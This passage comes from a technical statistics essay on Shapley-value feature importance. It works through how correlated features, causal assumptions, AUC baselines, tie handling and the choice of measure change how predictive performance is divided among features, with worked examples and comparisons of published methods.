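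Verdinelli and Wasserman make a broader complaint, which they call correlation distortion. In their view, importance should reflect how strongly the outcome depends on a feature and should be unaffected by how that feature is related to the others. They test this on an outcome equal to βX₁ + γ(X₂ + … + X_d) plus noise, where every feature has variance 1. The importance of X₁, in units of variance, is:

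| Coefficients | Features | Leave-one-out | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ has one (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only X₁ has one (γ = 0) | All identical | 0 | β²/d |
| All but X₁ have one (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All but X₁ have one (β = 0) | All identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

(The paper gives the last entry as γ²d², but that exceeds the explained variance, γ²(d − 1)², which the d identical features divide equally.) With twenty identical features, each receives only a twentieth of the total. Someone reading the shares could conclude that none of the features matters, although together they account for all the explained variance. In the last row, X₁ can receive a large share even though it doesn't appear in the equation.

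The rows with identical features are a weaker objection to the Shapley value than they look. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, then βX₁ and βX₂ are the same function, and no fact about the population settles which of the two the outcome depends on. The zero coefficient only reflects how someone chose to write the equation. Verdinelli and Wasserman partly accept this. They think the importance of X₁ can't be estimated in such a case, and they call the choice between that answer and Shapley's a matter of opinion. The urine test is a harder case for defenders of the Shapley value, because a correlation of 0.6 leaves no doubt about which test the outcome depends on.

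The defence is that the urine test does predict the outcome, so anyone without the blood test would do better with it than with nothing. According to Iooss and Prieur, a strength of Shapley effects is that they divide the joint contribution of correlated inputs among those inputs. Williamson and Feng write that the shares "clearly address the issue of correlated features", because features that duplicate each other split the credit instead of both scoring zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that duplicate features share the credit but doubt that this solves the problem.

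*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* recounts a similar dispute over explanations of fitted models. Adler and colleagues want a measure to pick up indirect influence, because it can expose a model that uses one feature as a proxy for another. The standard example is redlining, where a lender discriminates by neighbourhood instead of by race. Merrick and Taly call it paradoxical to credit a feature that could change without changing the model's output. Both positions make sense, because a measure of indirect influence is needed to find proxies but not to check which inputs a program uses.

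Sharing credit among correlated features does the most harm when the goal is to choose features. The counterexamples mentioned earlier, from *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, concern this use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* adds that giving importance to irrelevant features undermines scientific discovery, which often depends on separating relevant features from irrelevant ones.

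A redundant feature can even receive the largest share. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent measurements, each with variance 1. A third feature is a summary score, equal to that sum plus an error with variance 0.5. The two measurements predict the outcome perfectly, so the score adds nothing to them. Yet the Shapley rule gives the score 0.378 of the R-squared and each measurement only 0.311. A researcher who kept the two features with the largest shares would keep the score and one measurement, for an R-squared of 0.83 instead of 1. But a researcher who could use only one feature would be right to choose the score, which has an R-squared of 0.8 alone, compared with 0.5 for either measurement.

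The disagreement is therefore partly about which other features will be available when someone makes a prediction. If they are all certain to be there, a redundant feature is worth nothing and exclusion is reasonable, but the same feature can be worth a lot if some of the others may be missing. *Disentangled Feature Importance* similarly bases the choice of method on its purpose. It recommends measuring what a feature adds to the others when the goal is to select features or to acquire or compress data. It recommends sharing when the goal is to describe how a predictive signal is spread across correlated measurements, such as genes that rise and fall together.

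### Why the shares are not causal effects

Grömping's own argument against exclusion is causal. Suppose that x₂ is now the dose of the toxin that the patient swallowed, rather than its concentration in the urine, and that its correlation with the blood concentration is still 0.6. The dose affects the illness only through the blood, so its coefficient is zero once the blood concentration is known, just as the urine test's was. But reducing the dose would make patients less ill, whereas diluting their urine would not. Grömping illustrates this with two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression equation. Giving a feature with a zero coefficient no share of R-squared is unreasonable in the diagram where it influences the outcome through the other features, but appropriate in the one where it has no such influence.

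The dose and the urine test each explain 0.36 of the variance alone and add nothing once the blood test is in the model, so any rule that uses only subset values must give them the same share. Grömping therefore sees the transfer of credit in the LMG formula as a precaution for a researcher who doesn't know which causal structure is correct.

This limits what anyone can infer from the shares. Williamson and Feng suggest that a feature's predictive value can help researchers understand the mechanisms that connect it with the outcome. But SPVIM, their measure, depends only on the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, and very different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. A large share may help a researcher decide where to look for a cause, but the size of a share doesn't establish whether changing the feature would change the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman likewise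 distinguish population importance from causal importance, which concerns what would have happened if a feature had been different.

### Rules that treat the unused feature differently

Several methods keep the general idea of comparing subsets of features but change how they combine the comparisons.

Feldman's alternative to LMG, *proportional marginal variance decomposition* (PMVD), also averages over orders, but with weights that depend on the data instead of equal weights. An order receives a large weight if the features that add little to the others come late in it. With two features of variance 1, correlated or not, the order that starts with x₁ has weight β₁²/(β₁² + β₂²). For f = x₁ this weight is 1, so x₁ receives everything and x₂ nothing. PMVD satisfies all four of Grömping's criteria, including exclusion.

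Verdinelli and Wasserman define a *decorrelated* score, which is what a feature's leave-one-out score would be if the feature were independent of the others but the outcome depended on all of them in the same way. The urine test's decorrelated score is zero. They call this approach a Faustian bargain, because the calculation needs predictions for combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. With height and weight as features, for example, it would need predictions for very tall people who weigh as much as a small child. In one of their simulations, the second feature was three times the square of the first plus some noise, so most combinations of the two never appeared in the data, and the decorrelated score was far too low.

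They recommend a simpler correction, which divides the ordinary leave-one-out score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.6, leaving out x₁ loses 0.64 of the variance, which is also the part of x₁'s variance that x₂ can't predict. The normalized score is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In any linear model, a feature's normalized score equals its squared coefficient. However, the scores no longer divide R-squared. For the outcome x₁ − 0.3x₂, they add up to 1.09, but the total variance is 0.73.

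Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced in 2020, drop the symmetry axiom. If one feature is known to cause another, they count only the orders in which the cause comes first. The dose therefore enters before the blood test and receives 0.36, while the urine test enters after the blood test and receives 0. The ordinary Shapley share of 0.18 is halfway between these values, which fits Grömping's description of it as a precaution.

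van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the idea to cancer. When researchers add genetic data to a model that already has clinical variables, the improvement is often disappointingly small. This may happen because genes affect the outcome partly through the state of the disease, which the clinical variables already describe. Their main example is a dataset of 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that the study counted. They treat the genes, the tumour stage and background variables such as age as groups, and require the genes to enter before the stage. With one feature of each kind, this leaves three of the six possible orders. In a small simulation with four variables, the asymmetric division of R-squared made the gene feature twice as important as disease state, and the symmetric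 division made it half as important.

The ratio changes fourfold depending on the assumed direction of cause and effect, and the division provides no way to check that assumption. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. It matters less when the direction is hardly in doubt, as with inherited genes and a later disease, than for measurements such as gene activity in a tumour, which the disease could also affect.

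*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average of a feature's marginal contributions with the smallest of them, in order to select features. Its example is a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and only X₃ affects the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise with variance 1, so X₁ alone explains a variance of 1, X₂ explains 2 and X₃ explains 3. The Shapley shares are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. But X₁ adds nothing once X₂ is known, and X₂ adds nothing once X₃ is known, so the minimum is zero for both. X₃ always adds at least 1 and is the only feature MinShap keeps.

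The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to some subset also adds nothing to any larger one. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition from two assumptions, that the outcome doesn't affect any of the features and that no effects cancel out by coincidence. The condition fails for the product of Z and W described earlier, where neither feature helps alone, so MinShap would discard both. If two tests were identical, MinShap would discard both of them too.

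When the condition does hold, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero, so MinShap and leave-one-out would select the same features with perfect knowledge of the population. But Zheng and Raskutti report that, when data are limited, combining comparisons across many subsets made MinShap's selections more accurate and more stable than those of existing methods, including leave-one-out.

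**Passing through independent features.** *Disentangled Feature Importance* takes the opposite side from exclusion. It first translates the correlated features into independent hidden ones, then measures the importance of these, and finally passes the importance back to the original features according to how strongly each is connected with each hidden feature. For the blood and urine tests, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. With a correlation of 0.6, and normally distributed features, the translation is

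$$x_1 = \sqrt{0.9}\,z_1 + \sqrt{0.1}\,z_2, \qquad x_2 = \sqrt{0.1}\,z_1 + \sqrt{0.9}\,z_2,$$

where z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1. Since the outcome is x₁, the hidden feature z₁ accounts for 0.9 of the variance and z₂ for 0.1. The blood test takes back nine tenths of the first amount and one tenth of the second, which makes 0.82. The urine test receives the remaining 0.18, the same as its Shapley share.

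This agreement arises because, in linear models with normally distributed features, the method reproduces a division of R-squared that Genizi published in 1993. For two features, algebra shows that Genizi's division is identical to LMG. The method's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a new model for each subset of features. The reported results were stable in simulations and on data about HIV resistance to antibodies. If the hidden features interact, though, the scores count each interaction once for every feature involved, so they add up to more than the variance explained.

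For f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.6, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 1 | 0.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0 |
| Shapley share (LMG) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| PMVD | 1 | 0 |
| Normalized or decorrelated leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, x₂ causes x₁ | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| MinShap | 0.64 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.82 | 0.18 |

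PMVD and the normalized score give an unused feature zero credit, as most people would expect, but they become unstable when features are very similar. For example, two populations might each have a correlation of 0.99 between x₁ and x₂, with the outcome equal to x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second. The two outcomes are almost the same, since their difference has a variance of only 0.02. Yet both rules give all the credit to x₁ in the first population and all of it to x₂ in the second, while the Shapley shares change only from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. With a noisy outcome and a modest sample, a researcher often couldn't tell which population the data came from, so a rule that gives the unused feature zero credit may give zero to the wrong feature.

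## When the measure does not start at zero: AUC and its baseline

A model with no features has an R-squared of zero, so dividing the invented population's R-squared of 0.185 is the same as dividing the improvement over that model. The same model has an AUC of 0.5. The Shapley rule divides only the improvement over this baseline, because no feature contributes to the first 0.5. People who overlook this may describe a correct share misleadingly or calculate a wrong one.

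### What AUC shares add up to

The efficiency axiom holds because adding all the features, in any order, takes the score from v(∅) to v(N), so their average contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅). For AUC, v(∅) is 0.5, so the sum is AUC − 0.5 and the estimand is the amount by which AUC exceeds chance. Williamson and Feng note that the empty set can have a nonzero value under measures such as AUC, and they use this in their test of whether a feature has any importance.

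Pelegrina and Siraj (2022), in *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning*, subtract 0.5, the AUC of a random classifier, from the AUC of every subset of features before applying the Shapley formula. They tried this method, ShapAUC, on 1,372 images of genuine and forged banknotes, using four features and a simple classifier. The AUC was 0.9403, leaving 0.4403 to divide among the features. A feature called variance received 0.3108, while kurtosis received 0.0056 and entropy 0.0020. Their chart shows the random classifier's 0.50 as a separate bar beside those for the features.

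Shapley values can also divide the true positive rate at a single point on the ROC curve. A classifier that scores cases at random flags the same proportion of positive and negative cases at any cut-off, so if it flags 20% of the negative cases, it also flags 20% of the positive ones. At the same false positive rate, the banknote classifier caught 91.59% of the positive cases, leaving 71.59 percentage points to divide among the features. The random classifier's true positive rate rises from 0 to 1 along the curve, and its average is 0.5, which is the baseline for AUC.

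A method that scores the same fitted model throughout needs a different way to set its baseline, because the model cannot run without its inputs. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) uses one such method, XPER, to divide the AUC of a credit-scoring model among ten features.

In the invented population, marker A's share can become either of two percentages:

| | A | B | No feature | Total |
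|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of AUC | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.5 | 0.718 |
| Percentage of the gain over chance | 39% | 61% | – | 100% |
| Percentage of the AUC | 12% | 18% | 70% | 100% |

"Marker A accounts for 39% of the gain over chance" means that the best function of both markers has an AUC 0.218 above chance, and that the Shapley rule assigns 39% of this gain to A. "Marker A accounts for 12% of the AUC" gives the same contribution as a percentage of the whole AUC, most of which is baseline. The figure is correct, but a reader would naturally assume that marker B accounts for the other 88%, when it accounts for only 18%. On this scale, even a single feature that predicted the outcome perfectly would account for only 50% of the AUC.

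The first percentage is better to report, but it should be reported with the total. A marker could also account for 39% of the gain if the AUC were 0.51, but its share would be only 0.004.

### Shifting and stretching the scale

Subtracting 0.5 from every subset value, as Pelegrina and Siraj do, leaves the shares exactly as they were. Suppose someone adds any constant c to every subset value, including that of the empty set. Each marginal contribution becomes

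$$\big[v(S\cup\{j\})+c\big]-\big[v(S)+c\big] = v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S).$$

The constant cancels. Since every share is an average of marginal contributions, no share changes.

Multiplying every subset value by a positive number a multiplies each marginal contribution, and therefore each share, by a. Williamson and Feng call this property linearity. Together with the result for adding a constant c, it covers any change of the form a·v + c.

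The most common example is the *Gini coefficient*, 2 × AUC − 1, which lenders often use to judge credit-scoring models. It is 0 for a function with no features and 1 for a perfect one. Multiplying by 2 doubles the shares, and subtracting 1 doesn't change them. Marker A's share becomes 0.172 and marker B's 0.265, out of a total of 0.437.

The Gini coefficient is also the proportion of pairs that the function ranks correctly minus the proportion that it ranks the wrong way round, with ties counting toward neither. With both markers this is (9,524,375 − 1,674,375) / 17,977,500, which is again 0.437. Marker A accounts for 39% of both the Gini coefficient and the gain in AUC over chance.

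Switching between AUC and Gini therefore changes the total and its units but not the ranking of the features or their percentages of the gain. If one study gives a marker a share of 0.086 in AUC and another gives it 0.172 in Gini, they may have found the same thing. A curved transformation, such as taking the logarithm of the AUC, can change how the gain divides among the features because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

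### Setting only the empty-set value to zero

Someone who follows the game theorists' convention might set the value of the empty set to 0 and leave the AUC of every other subset unchanged. This changes the shares because it alters only one value instead of shifting the whole scale.

Each feature joins the empty set in one order out of p, so that contribution has a weight of 1/p. The error makes the contribution 0.5 too large, which raises every share by 0.5/p. A feature that is pure noise gains as much as any other:

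| | Correct shares | Error, two markers | Error, two markers and a noise feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 0.086 | 0.336 | 0.253 |
| Marker B | 0.132 | 0.382 | 0.299 |
| Noise | 0 | – | 0.167 |
| Sum | 0.218 | 0.718 | 0.718 |

The mistake is easy to miss because the shares now add up to the whole AUC and the ranking is still right, since every feature gains the same amount. But the proportions are wrong. With two markers, A appears to account for 47% of the total instead of 39%. When the noise feature is added, it receives more than B's correct share.

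The total share given to noise grows as more noise features are added. If the data contained the two markers and eight noise features, each noise feature would receive 0.05, and the eight together would receive 0.4, more than half of the AUC. Someone who kept every feature with a share of at least 0.05 would keep all eight noise features.

The error at least doubles the average share. It adds 0.5/p to each share, and the average correct share is at most 0.5/p because AUC can exceed chance by at most 0.5. In the banknote data, the error would have raised entropy's share from 0.002 to 0.127. The simplest check is to add up the shares, which total AUC − 0.5 if they are correct and AUC if they contain the error.

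### Ties

The baseline is 0.5 only if each tie counts as one half. Under the strict formula that Williamson and colleagues print, a constant prediction has an AUC of 0 because it never ranks one person above another.

The two conventions are easy to compare for a single yes-or-no feature. Let *sensitivity* be the proportion of ill people who carry the marker, and *specificity* the proportion of healthy people who don't. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that the strict AUC is sensitivity times specificity, and that the AUC with half credit for ties is their average. For the two markers this gives:

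| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Strict AUC (product) | AUC with half credit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 0.191 | 0.993 | 0.190 | 0.592 |
| Marker B | 0.713 | 0.565 | 0.403 | 0.639 |

The strict version penalizes marker A heavily because few people carry A, so most pairs consist of two non-carriers and are ties. The strict AUC is 0.530 with both markers and 0 for the empty set. Marker A's share is 0.159, the average of 0.190 and 0.530 − 0.403, and marker B's is 0.371. A's part of the total falls from 39% to 30%.

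The strict version has a more serious problem, which appears if a clerk tosses a fair coin for every person and records the result as a feature. The coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so its strict AUC is 0.25, higher than marker A's. It also adds something to every subset, because ranking tied people at random gets a quarter of the tied pairs right, counting both members' tosses, and the strict formula has no penalty for the quarter that come out wrong. The shares are:

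| Features | Credit for ties | A | B | Coin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two markers | Half | 0.086 | 0.132 | – | 0.218 |
| Two markers | None | 0.159 | 0.371 | – | 0.530 |
| Two markers and a coin | Half | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.218 |
| Two markers and a coin | None | 0.142 | 0.314 | 0.168 | 0.624 |

The coin, a useless feature, now ranks above marker A. It is also an exception to Williamson and colleagues' result that ranking people by risk maximizes AUC. If the coin is the only feature, everyone has the same risk, so ranking people by risk gives an AUC of 0 under the strict formula, while ranking them by the coin gives 0.25. The result holds if ties earn half credit or if ties in risk hardly ever occur.

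The strict formula distorts Shapley shares even when the features are continuous. A function of at least one continuous feature can avoid ties, so the strict formula changes only the value of the empty set, from 0.5 to 0. As before, this error adds 0.5/p to every feature's share.

Muschelli nevertheless sees merit in the strict version. A yes-or-no test has only one useful cut-off, so its ROC curve has a single point between the two corners. Giving half credit for ties is equivalent to joining that point to the corners with straight lines, which suggests that the test can achieve other combinations of sensitivity and specificity. In Muschelli's example of 169 cases, the AUC is 0.604 with half credit and 0.364 without it. Muschelli recommends that researchers state how they handled ties.

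That concern is reasonable when reading an ROC curve, although a clinic could reach the points on those lines by choosing at random which of the tied people to flag. When dividing a score among features, it matters more that noise receives nothing, a requirement that half credit meets and the strict version doesn't.

### What the vimp software does

The R package vimp, which implements Williamson and Feng's method, gives the empty set an AUC of 0.5. Its main function, in *R/sp_vim.R*, splits the data into folds and, for the empty set, predicts the fold's average outcome for everyone in that fold. The function in *R/measure_auc.R* passes these predictions to the ROCR package to calculate the AUC. The ROCR code, in *R/performance_measures.R*, connects the points of the curve with straight lines and adds up the area under them. With a constant prediction, the curve has only the two corner points,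 and the area under the line between them is 0.5.

The baseline is exactly 0.5 partly because *estimate.predictiveness_measure* calculates the AUC within each fold and then averages the results. The average outcome differs slightly from fold to fold, so the predictions for the empty set are constant within a fold but not across the whole dataset. If the software pooled the folds before calculating the AUC, people in folds with more illness would have higher scores, and the empty set would seem to predict better than chance.

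The main function then requires the shares to add up to the value of the full set minus that of the empty set, which it stores separately. So vimp divides AUC − 0.5, even though the published formula uses a strict inequality. However, the calculation behind its standard errors gives ties no credit, so with yes-or-no features, the estimated shares and their standard errors count ties differently.

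Most other software also gives half credit. Muschelli ran the same 169 cases through four R packages, Python's scikit-learn, SAS and two Stata commands, roctab and rocreg. All returned 0.604 except rocreg, which returned 0.364.

### Baselines that move with prevalence

The baseline of AUC is the same in every population. For some other measures it depends on how common the outcome is.

*Accuracy* is the proportion of people whose outcome a function predicts correctly. Without any features, the best strategy is to predict the more common outcome for everyone, so the baseline is the proportion of people in the larger class, which is 0.765 in the invented population. The best function of both markers has an accuracy of 0.805. That leaves only 0.040 to divide between the markers, even though 0.805 sounds better than an AUC of 0.718.

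*Average precision* summarizes how well a function places the positive cases at the top of its ranking. Precision is the proportion of flagged people who are ill. The function flags more people as the cut-off falls, and average precision is the mean of the precision at which each ill person is first flagged. With no features, the function can only flag everyone or no one, so the baseline is the prevalence. One of vimp's tests, in *tests/testthat/test-binary_outcomes.R*, checks a similar fact by simulating 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 0.6 and confirming that a constant prediction has a precision of about 0.60.

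Pelegrina and Siraj get this baseline wrong. They extend their method to the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, and assume that a random classifier scores 0.50. They then apply it to a version of the banknote data in which only 10% of the notes are forged. If the forged notes are the positive class, the baseline should be 0.10. The area with all four features was 0.7467, so the method should have divided 0.6467 among them instead of 0.2467, and each feature's share is 0.10 too low.

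Correcting the baseline doesn't change the ranking of the features, but it may change the signs of their shares. Pelegrina and Siraj report negative shares for kurtosis and entropy and recommend removing both. The correction would raise those shares and might make them positive. The recommendation has better support from another result, since the AUC rose to 0.8652 when they retrained the classifier without the two features.

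A moving baseline also makes it hard to compare populations. Suppose a specialist clinic sees patients of whom half have the invented disease. Each combination of markers is as common among the clinic's ill patients as among ill people in general, and the same is true of the healthy. The markers therefore separate the ill from the healthy exactly as well as before. The scores of the best function of both markers are:

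| Measure | Population | Baseline | Score | Gain to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | General, 23.5% ill | 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.218 |
| AUC | Clinic, 50% ill | 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.218 |
| Accuracy | General, 23.5% ill | 0.765 | 0.805 | 0.040 |
| Accuracy | Clinic, 50% ill | 0.5 | 0.678 | 0.178 |
| Average precision | General, 23.5% ill | 0.235 | 0.447 | 0.212 |
| Average precision | Clinic, 50% ill | 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.180 |

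Accuracy is lower in the clinic, but the gain in accuracy that the markers divide is more than four times as large. Average precision is higher there, with a smaller gain to divide. Someone who compared a marker's share of either measure across the two populations could easily conclude that the marker itself worked differently in the clinic.

Expressing each gain as a proportion of the largest possible gain doesn't solve the problem. For accuracy, the markers achieve 17% of the possible improvement in the general population and 36% in the clinic. For average precision, the figures are 28% and 36%. A fixed baseline isn't enough either, because R-squared starts at zero in every population but its value generally still depends on prevalence.

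AUC stays the same here because it compares ill people with healthy people and does not depend on how many there are of each. It would change if the clinic's patients differed in other ways. For example, if most of the clinic's ill patients carried neither marker, both the AUC and the markers' shares of it would fall.

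## One population, four measures: how the ranking of features can reverse

Marker A accounts for most of the R-squared in the invented population, while marker B accounts for most of the gain in AUC. Both divisions are correct, and they use the same people, the same oracle prediction function and the same Shapley rule. They differ only because the measures differ. Deviance and accuracy, two other common measures, each give yet another division.

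### Deviance and accuracy

*Deviance* measures how surprising the actual outcomes are under the predicted probabilities. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains this idea through the *surprisal* of an event, which is −log₂ of its probability. An event with probability ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability ⅛ has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0. The average surprisal over all possible outcomes is the *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the outcome is.

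Following Williamson and colleagues, write θ for the prevalence. The deviance measure is then

$$V(f) = 1 - \frac{E\big[Y\log f(X) + (1-Y)\log\{1-f(X)\}\big]}{\theta\log\theta + (1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)}.$$

The numerator is the average surprisal under the predictions of f, and the denominator is the average surprisal for someone who knows only the prevalence. (The minus signs cancel.) Like R-squared, the measure is 0 for a function that predicts the prevalence for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The risk is again the oracle. Statisticians also call this measure McFadden's pseudo-R-squared.

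In the invented population, the outcome has an entropy of 0.787 bits. Knowing both markers reduces this uncertainty to an average of 0.659 bits. The average reduction, 0.127 bits, is the *mutual information* between the markers and the disease. Dividing it by 0.787 gives a deviance score of 0.162.

Covert and colleagues show that if the penalty is average surprisal and the model is optimal, the value of a subset of features is its mutual information with the outcome. A feature's Shapley share is then the average information it adds beyond the features that come before it. Deviance shares are the same quantities divided by the entropy of the outcome.

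Accuracy, the proportion of correct predictions, requires a function that outputs yes or no. The oracle outputs yes if the risk is above one half and no otherwise, so accuracy depends on which side of one half the risk falls.

### Four divisions

The subset values under the four measures are:

| Features available | R-squared | Deviance | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.765 |
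| A | 0.1295 | 0.0983 | 0.5925 | 0.805 |
| B | 0.0556 | 0.0523 | 0.6391 | 0.765 |
| A and B | 0.1851 | 0.1617 | 0.7183 | 0.805 |

Averaging over the two orders, as before, gives the shares:

| | R-squared | Deviance | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 0.1295 | 0.1039 | 0.0859 | 0.0400 |
| Share of B | 0.0556 | 0.0578 | 0.1325 | 0 |
| A as a percentage of the gain | 70% | 64% | 39% | 100% |
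| B as a percentage of the gain | 30% | 36% | 61% | 0% |

Depending on the measure, marker B can be the more important marker, the less important one or worthless. The percentages are comparable across columns, but the shares themselves are not, because each measure has its own units.

With only two features, subtracting one Shapley formula from the other leaves φ_A − φ_B = v({A}) − v({B}), so the ranking depends only on how well each feature predicts alone. We can therefore explain the reversal by comparing the two markers' individual performance under each measure.

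R-squared and deviance give similar results because both reward predicted risks that move away from the prevalence in the right direction, but by different amounts. Under R-squared, moving a group's risk up or down by 0.1 from the prevalence of 0.235 contributes 0.056 per person in the group. Under deviance, the move down contributes 0.058 and the move up 0.047. Marker A's value comes mainly from a large move up, from 0.235 to 0.9, so A receives a somewhat smaller share of the deviance than of R-squared.

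### Why R-squared and AUC disagree

AUC compares pairs of one ill and one healthy person. For a yes-or-no outcome, R-squared is also an average over these pairs.

Let r be the oracle's predicted risk. A person with risk r falls ill with probability r, so the mean risk among the ill is E[r²]/θ. Among the healthy it is (θ − E[r²])/(1 − θ). The difference between the two means is

$$\frac{E[r^2]}{\theta} - \frac{\theta - E[r^2]}{1-\theta} = \frac{E[r^2]-\theta^2}{\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = R^2.$$

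With both markers, the mean risk is 0.377 among the ill and 0.192 among the healthy, and the difference is the familiar 0.185. Now draw one ill person with features X₁ and one healthy person with features X₀. Then

$$R^2 = E\big[r(X_1)-r(X_0)\big], \qquad 2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1 = E\big[\mathrm{sign}\{r(X_1)-r(X_0)\}\big],$$

where the sign is 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. The second quantity is the Gini coefficient again. Both measures give credit for pairs in the right order and subtract it for pairs in the wrong order. R-squared weights each pair by the size of the gap in risk, whereas AUC gives every untied pair the same weight.

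A single yes-or-no feature produces only one size of gap, the difference in risk between carriers and non-carriers. Every pair that isn't a tie has this gap in one direction or the other, so

$$R^2 = (2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)\times(\text{risk difference}).$$

The two markers compare as follows:

| | Marker A alone | Marker B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ill person has the higher risk | 19.0% of pairs | 40.3% of pairs |
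| Tie | 80.4% | 47.2% |
| Healthy person has the higher risk | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 AUC − 1 | 0.185 | 0.278 |
| Risk difference | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| R-squared | 0.1295 | 0.0556 |

Marker A rarely puts a pair in the wrong order, but it cannot order four pairs in five because neither person carries it. Marker B puts far more pairs in the wrong order, yet it still scores higher when the pairs are counted. Multiplying by the risk difference then puts marker A ahead.

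The identity is a special case of a known result that the literature states in different terms. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) defines *informedness* as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which for a yes-or-no feature is 2 AUC − 1. *Markedness* is the corresponding quantity for predictions, and here it equals the risk difference. *Evaluation* (2020) gives the correlation between feature and outcome as the geometric mean of informedness and markedness, so R-squared, the square of that correlation, is their product.

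Writing q for the proportion of carriers and d for the risk difference shows how rarity enters:

$$2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1 = \frac{q(1-q)\,d}{\theta(1-\theta)}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{q(1-q)\,d^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The same factor, q(1 − q), lowers both measures for a rare marker. It is 0.0475 for A and 0.25 for B. But R-squared depends on the square of the risk difference, so a large effect can make up for rarity more easily than it can with AUC. With these carrier rates, A has the higher R-squared if its risk difference is more than 2.3 times B's, and the higher AUC only if it is more than 5.3 times B's. Any ratio between these limits reverses the ranking, and the actual ratio is 3.5.

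Features can also differ in whose risk they change most. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, simulated a disease with a baseline risk score and two candidate yes-or-no markers. The first marker multiplied everyone's odds of disease by the same factor. The second had its largest effect on people in the "gray zone", whose baseline risk was close to average. They fitted models to 500 people, tested them on another 500, and repeated this 10,000 times. One of their measures, the scaled Brier score, is R-squared for predicted probabilities.

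| | AUC | Scaled Brier (R-squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.822 | 0.306 |
| Gain from the first marker | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Gain from the second marker | 0.022 | 0.057 |

The second marker's gain is about 16% larger than the first's under AUC and 50% larger under R-squared. This is because a marker that moves an ill person's risk from average to high widens the gap between that person and every healthy person who already had a lower risk. R-squared rises with each of these gaps, but AUC rises only for pairs of one ill and one healthy person that were tied or in the wrong order. Wu and Lee regard the small gain in AUC as a defect of the measure, but whether it is one depends on the use, since someone who only needs a ranking gains nothing from wider gaps between people already in order.

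AUC can also show the larger gain. *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* describes a scenario in which a new marker raises AUC by 0.202 but leaves average precision almost unchanged. Average precision depends heavily on the people with the highest predicted risks, and the model with both markers did worse in that part of the ranking. Part of this disagreement must come from the models, because an oracle with an extra feature could not do worse in any part of the ranking.

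Changing the measure does not always reverse the ranking. Williamson and colleagues simulated two independent, normally distributed features with different effects and calculated how much predictive performance would fall without each. Removing the first reduced accuracy by 0.136 and AUC by 0.105, while removing the second reduced them by 0.236 and 0.221, so the second ranked first under both measures. They also analysed 611 HIV viruses to find out which of 13 groups of genetic features predict resistance to an antibody. The same five groups ranked highest under accuracy and AUC, although the size of their importance and the strength of the statistical evidence depended greatly on the measure. A reversal is more likely between a rare, decisive marker and a common, weak one than between features with similar distributions.

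### Why accuracy ignores marker B

If a group has risk r, predicting illness instead of health changes the proportion of correct predictions in that group from 1 − r to r. This is a gain of 2r − 1, which is positive only if r is above one half. Carriers of A have a risk of 0.9 and make up 5% of the population, so predicting illness for them raises overall accuracy by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

Marker B never changes the best guess about whether someone is ill. Among people without A, it raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, and the best guess is still "healthy". Among carriers of A, it raises the risk from 0.8 to 1.0, and the best guess is still "ill". B therefore adds nothing to any subset of features and is a null feature in the strict sense of the Shapley axiom, even though it triples the risk for most of its carriers.

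Williamson and Feng note that the null feature axiom matters in practice mainly for measures like accuracy. With continuous measures such as R-squared, two estimated scores are hardly ever exactly equal, so an estimated contribution is rarely exactly zero. With accuracy, an informative feature can easily get a share of zero, which shows only that the feature doesn't affect yes-or-no predictions at a cut-off of one half. If a clinic offered further tests to anyone with a risk above 0.2, marker B would determine who received them in most of the population.

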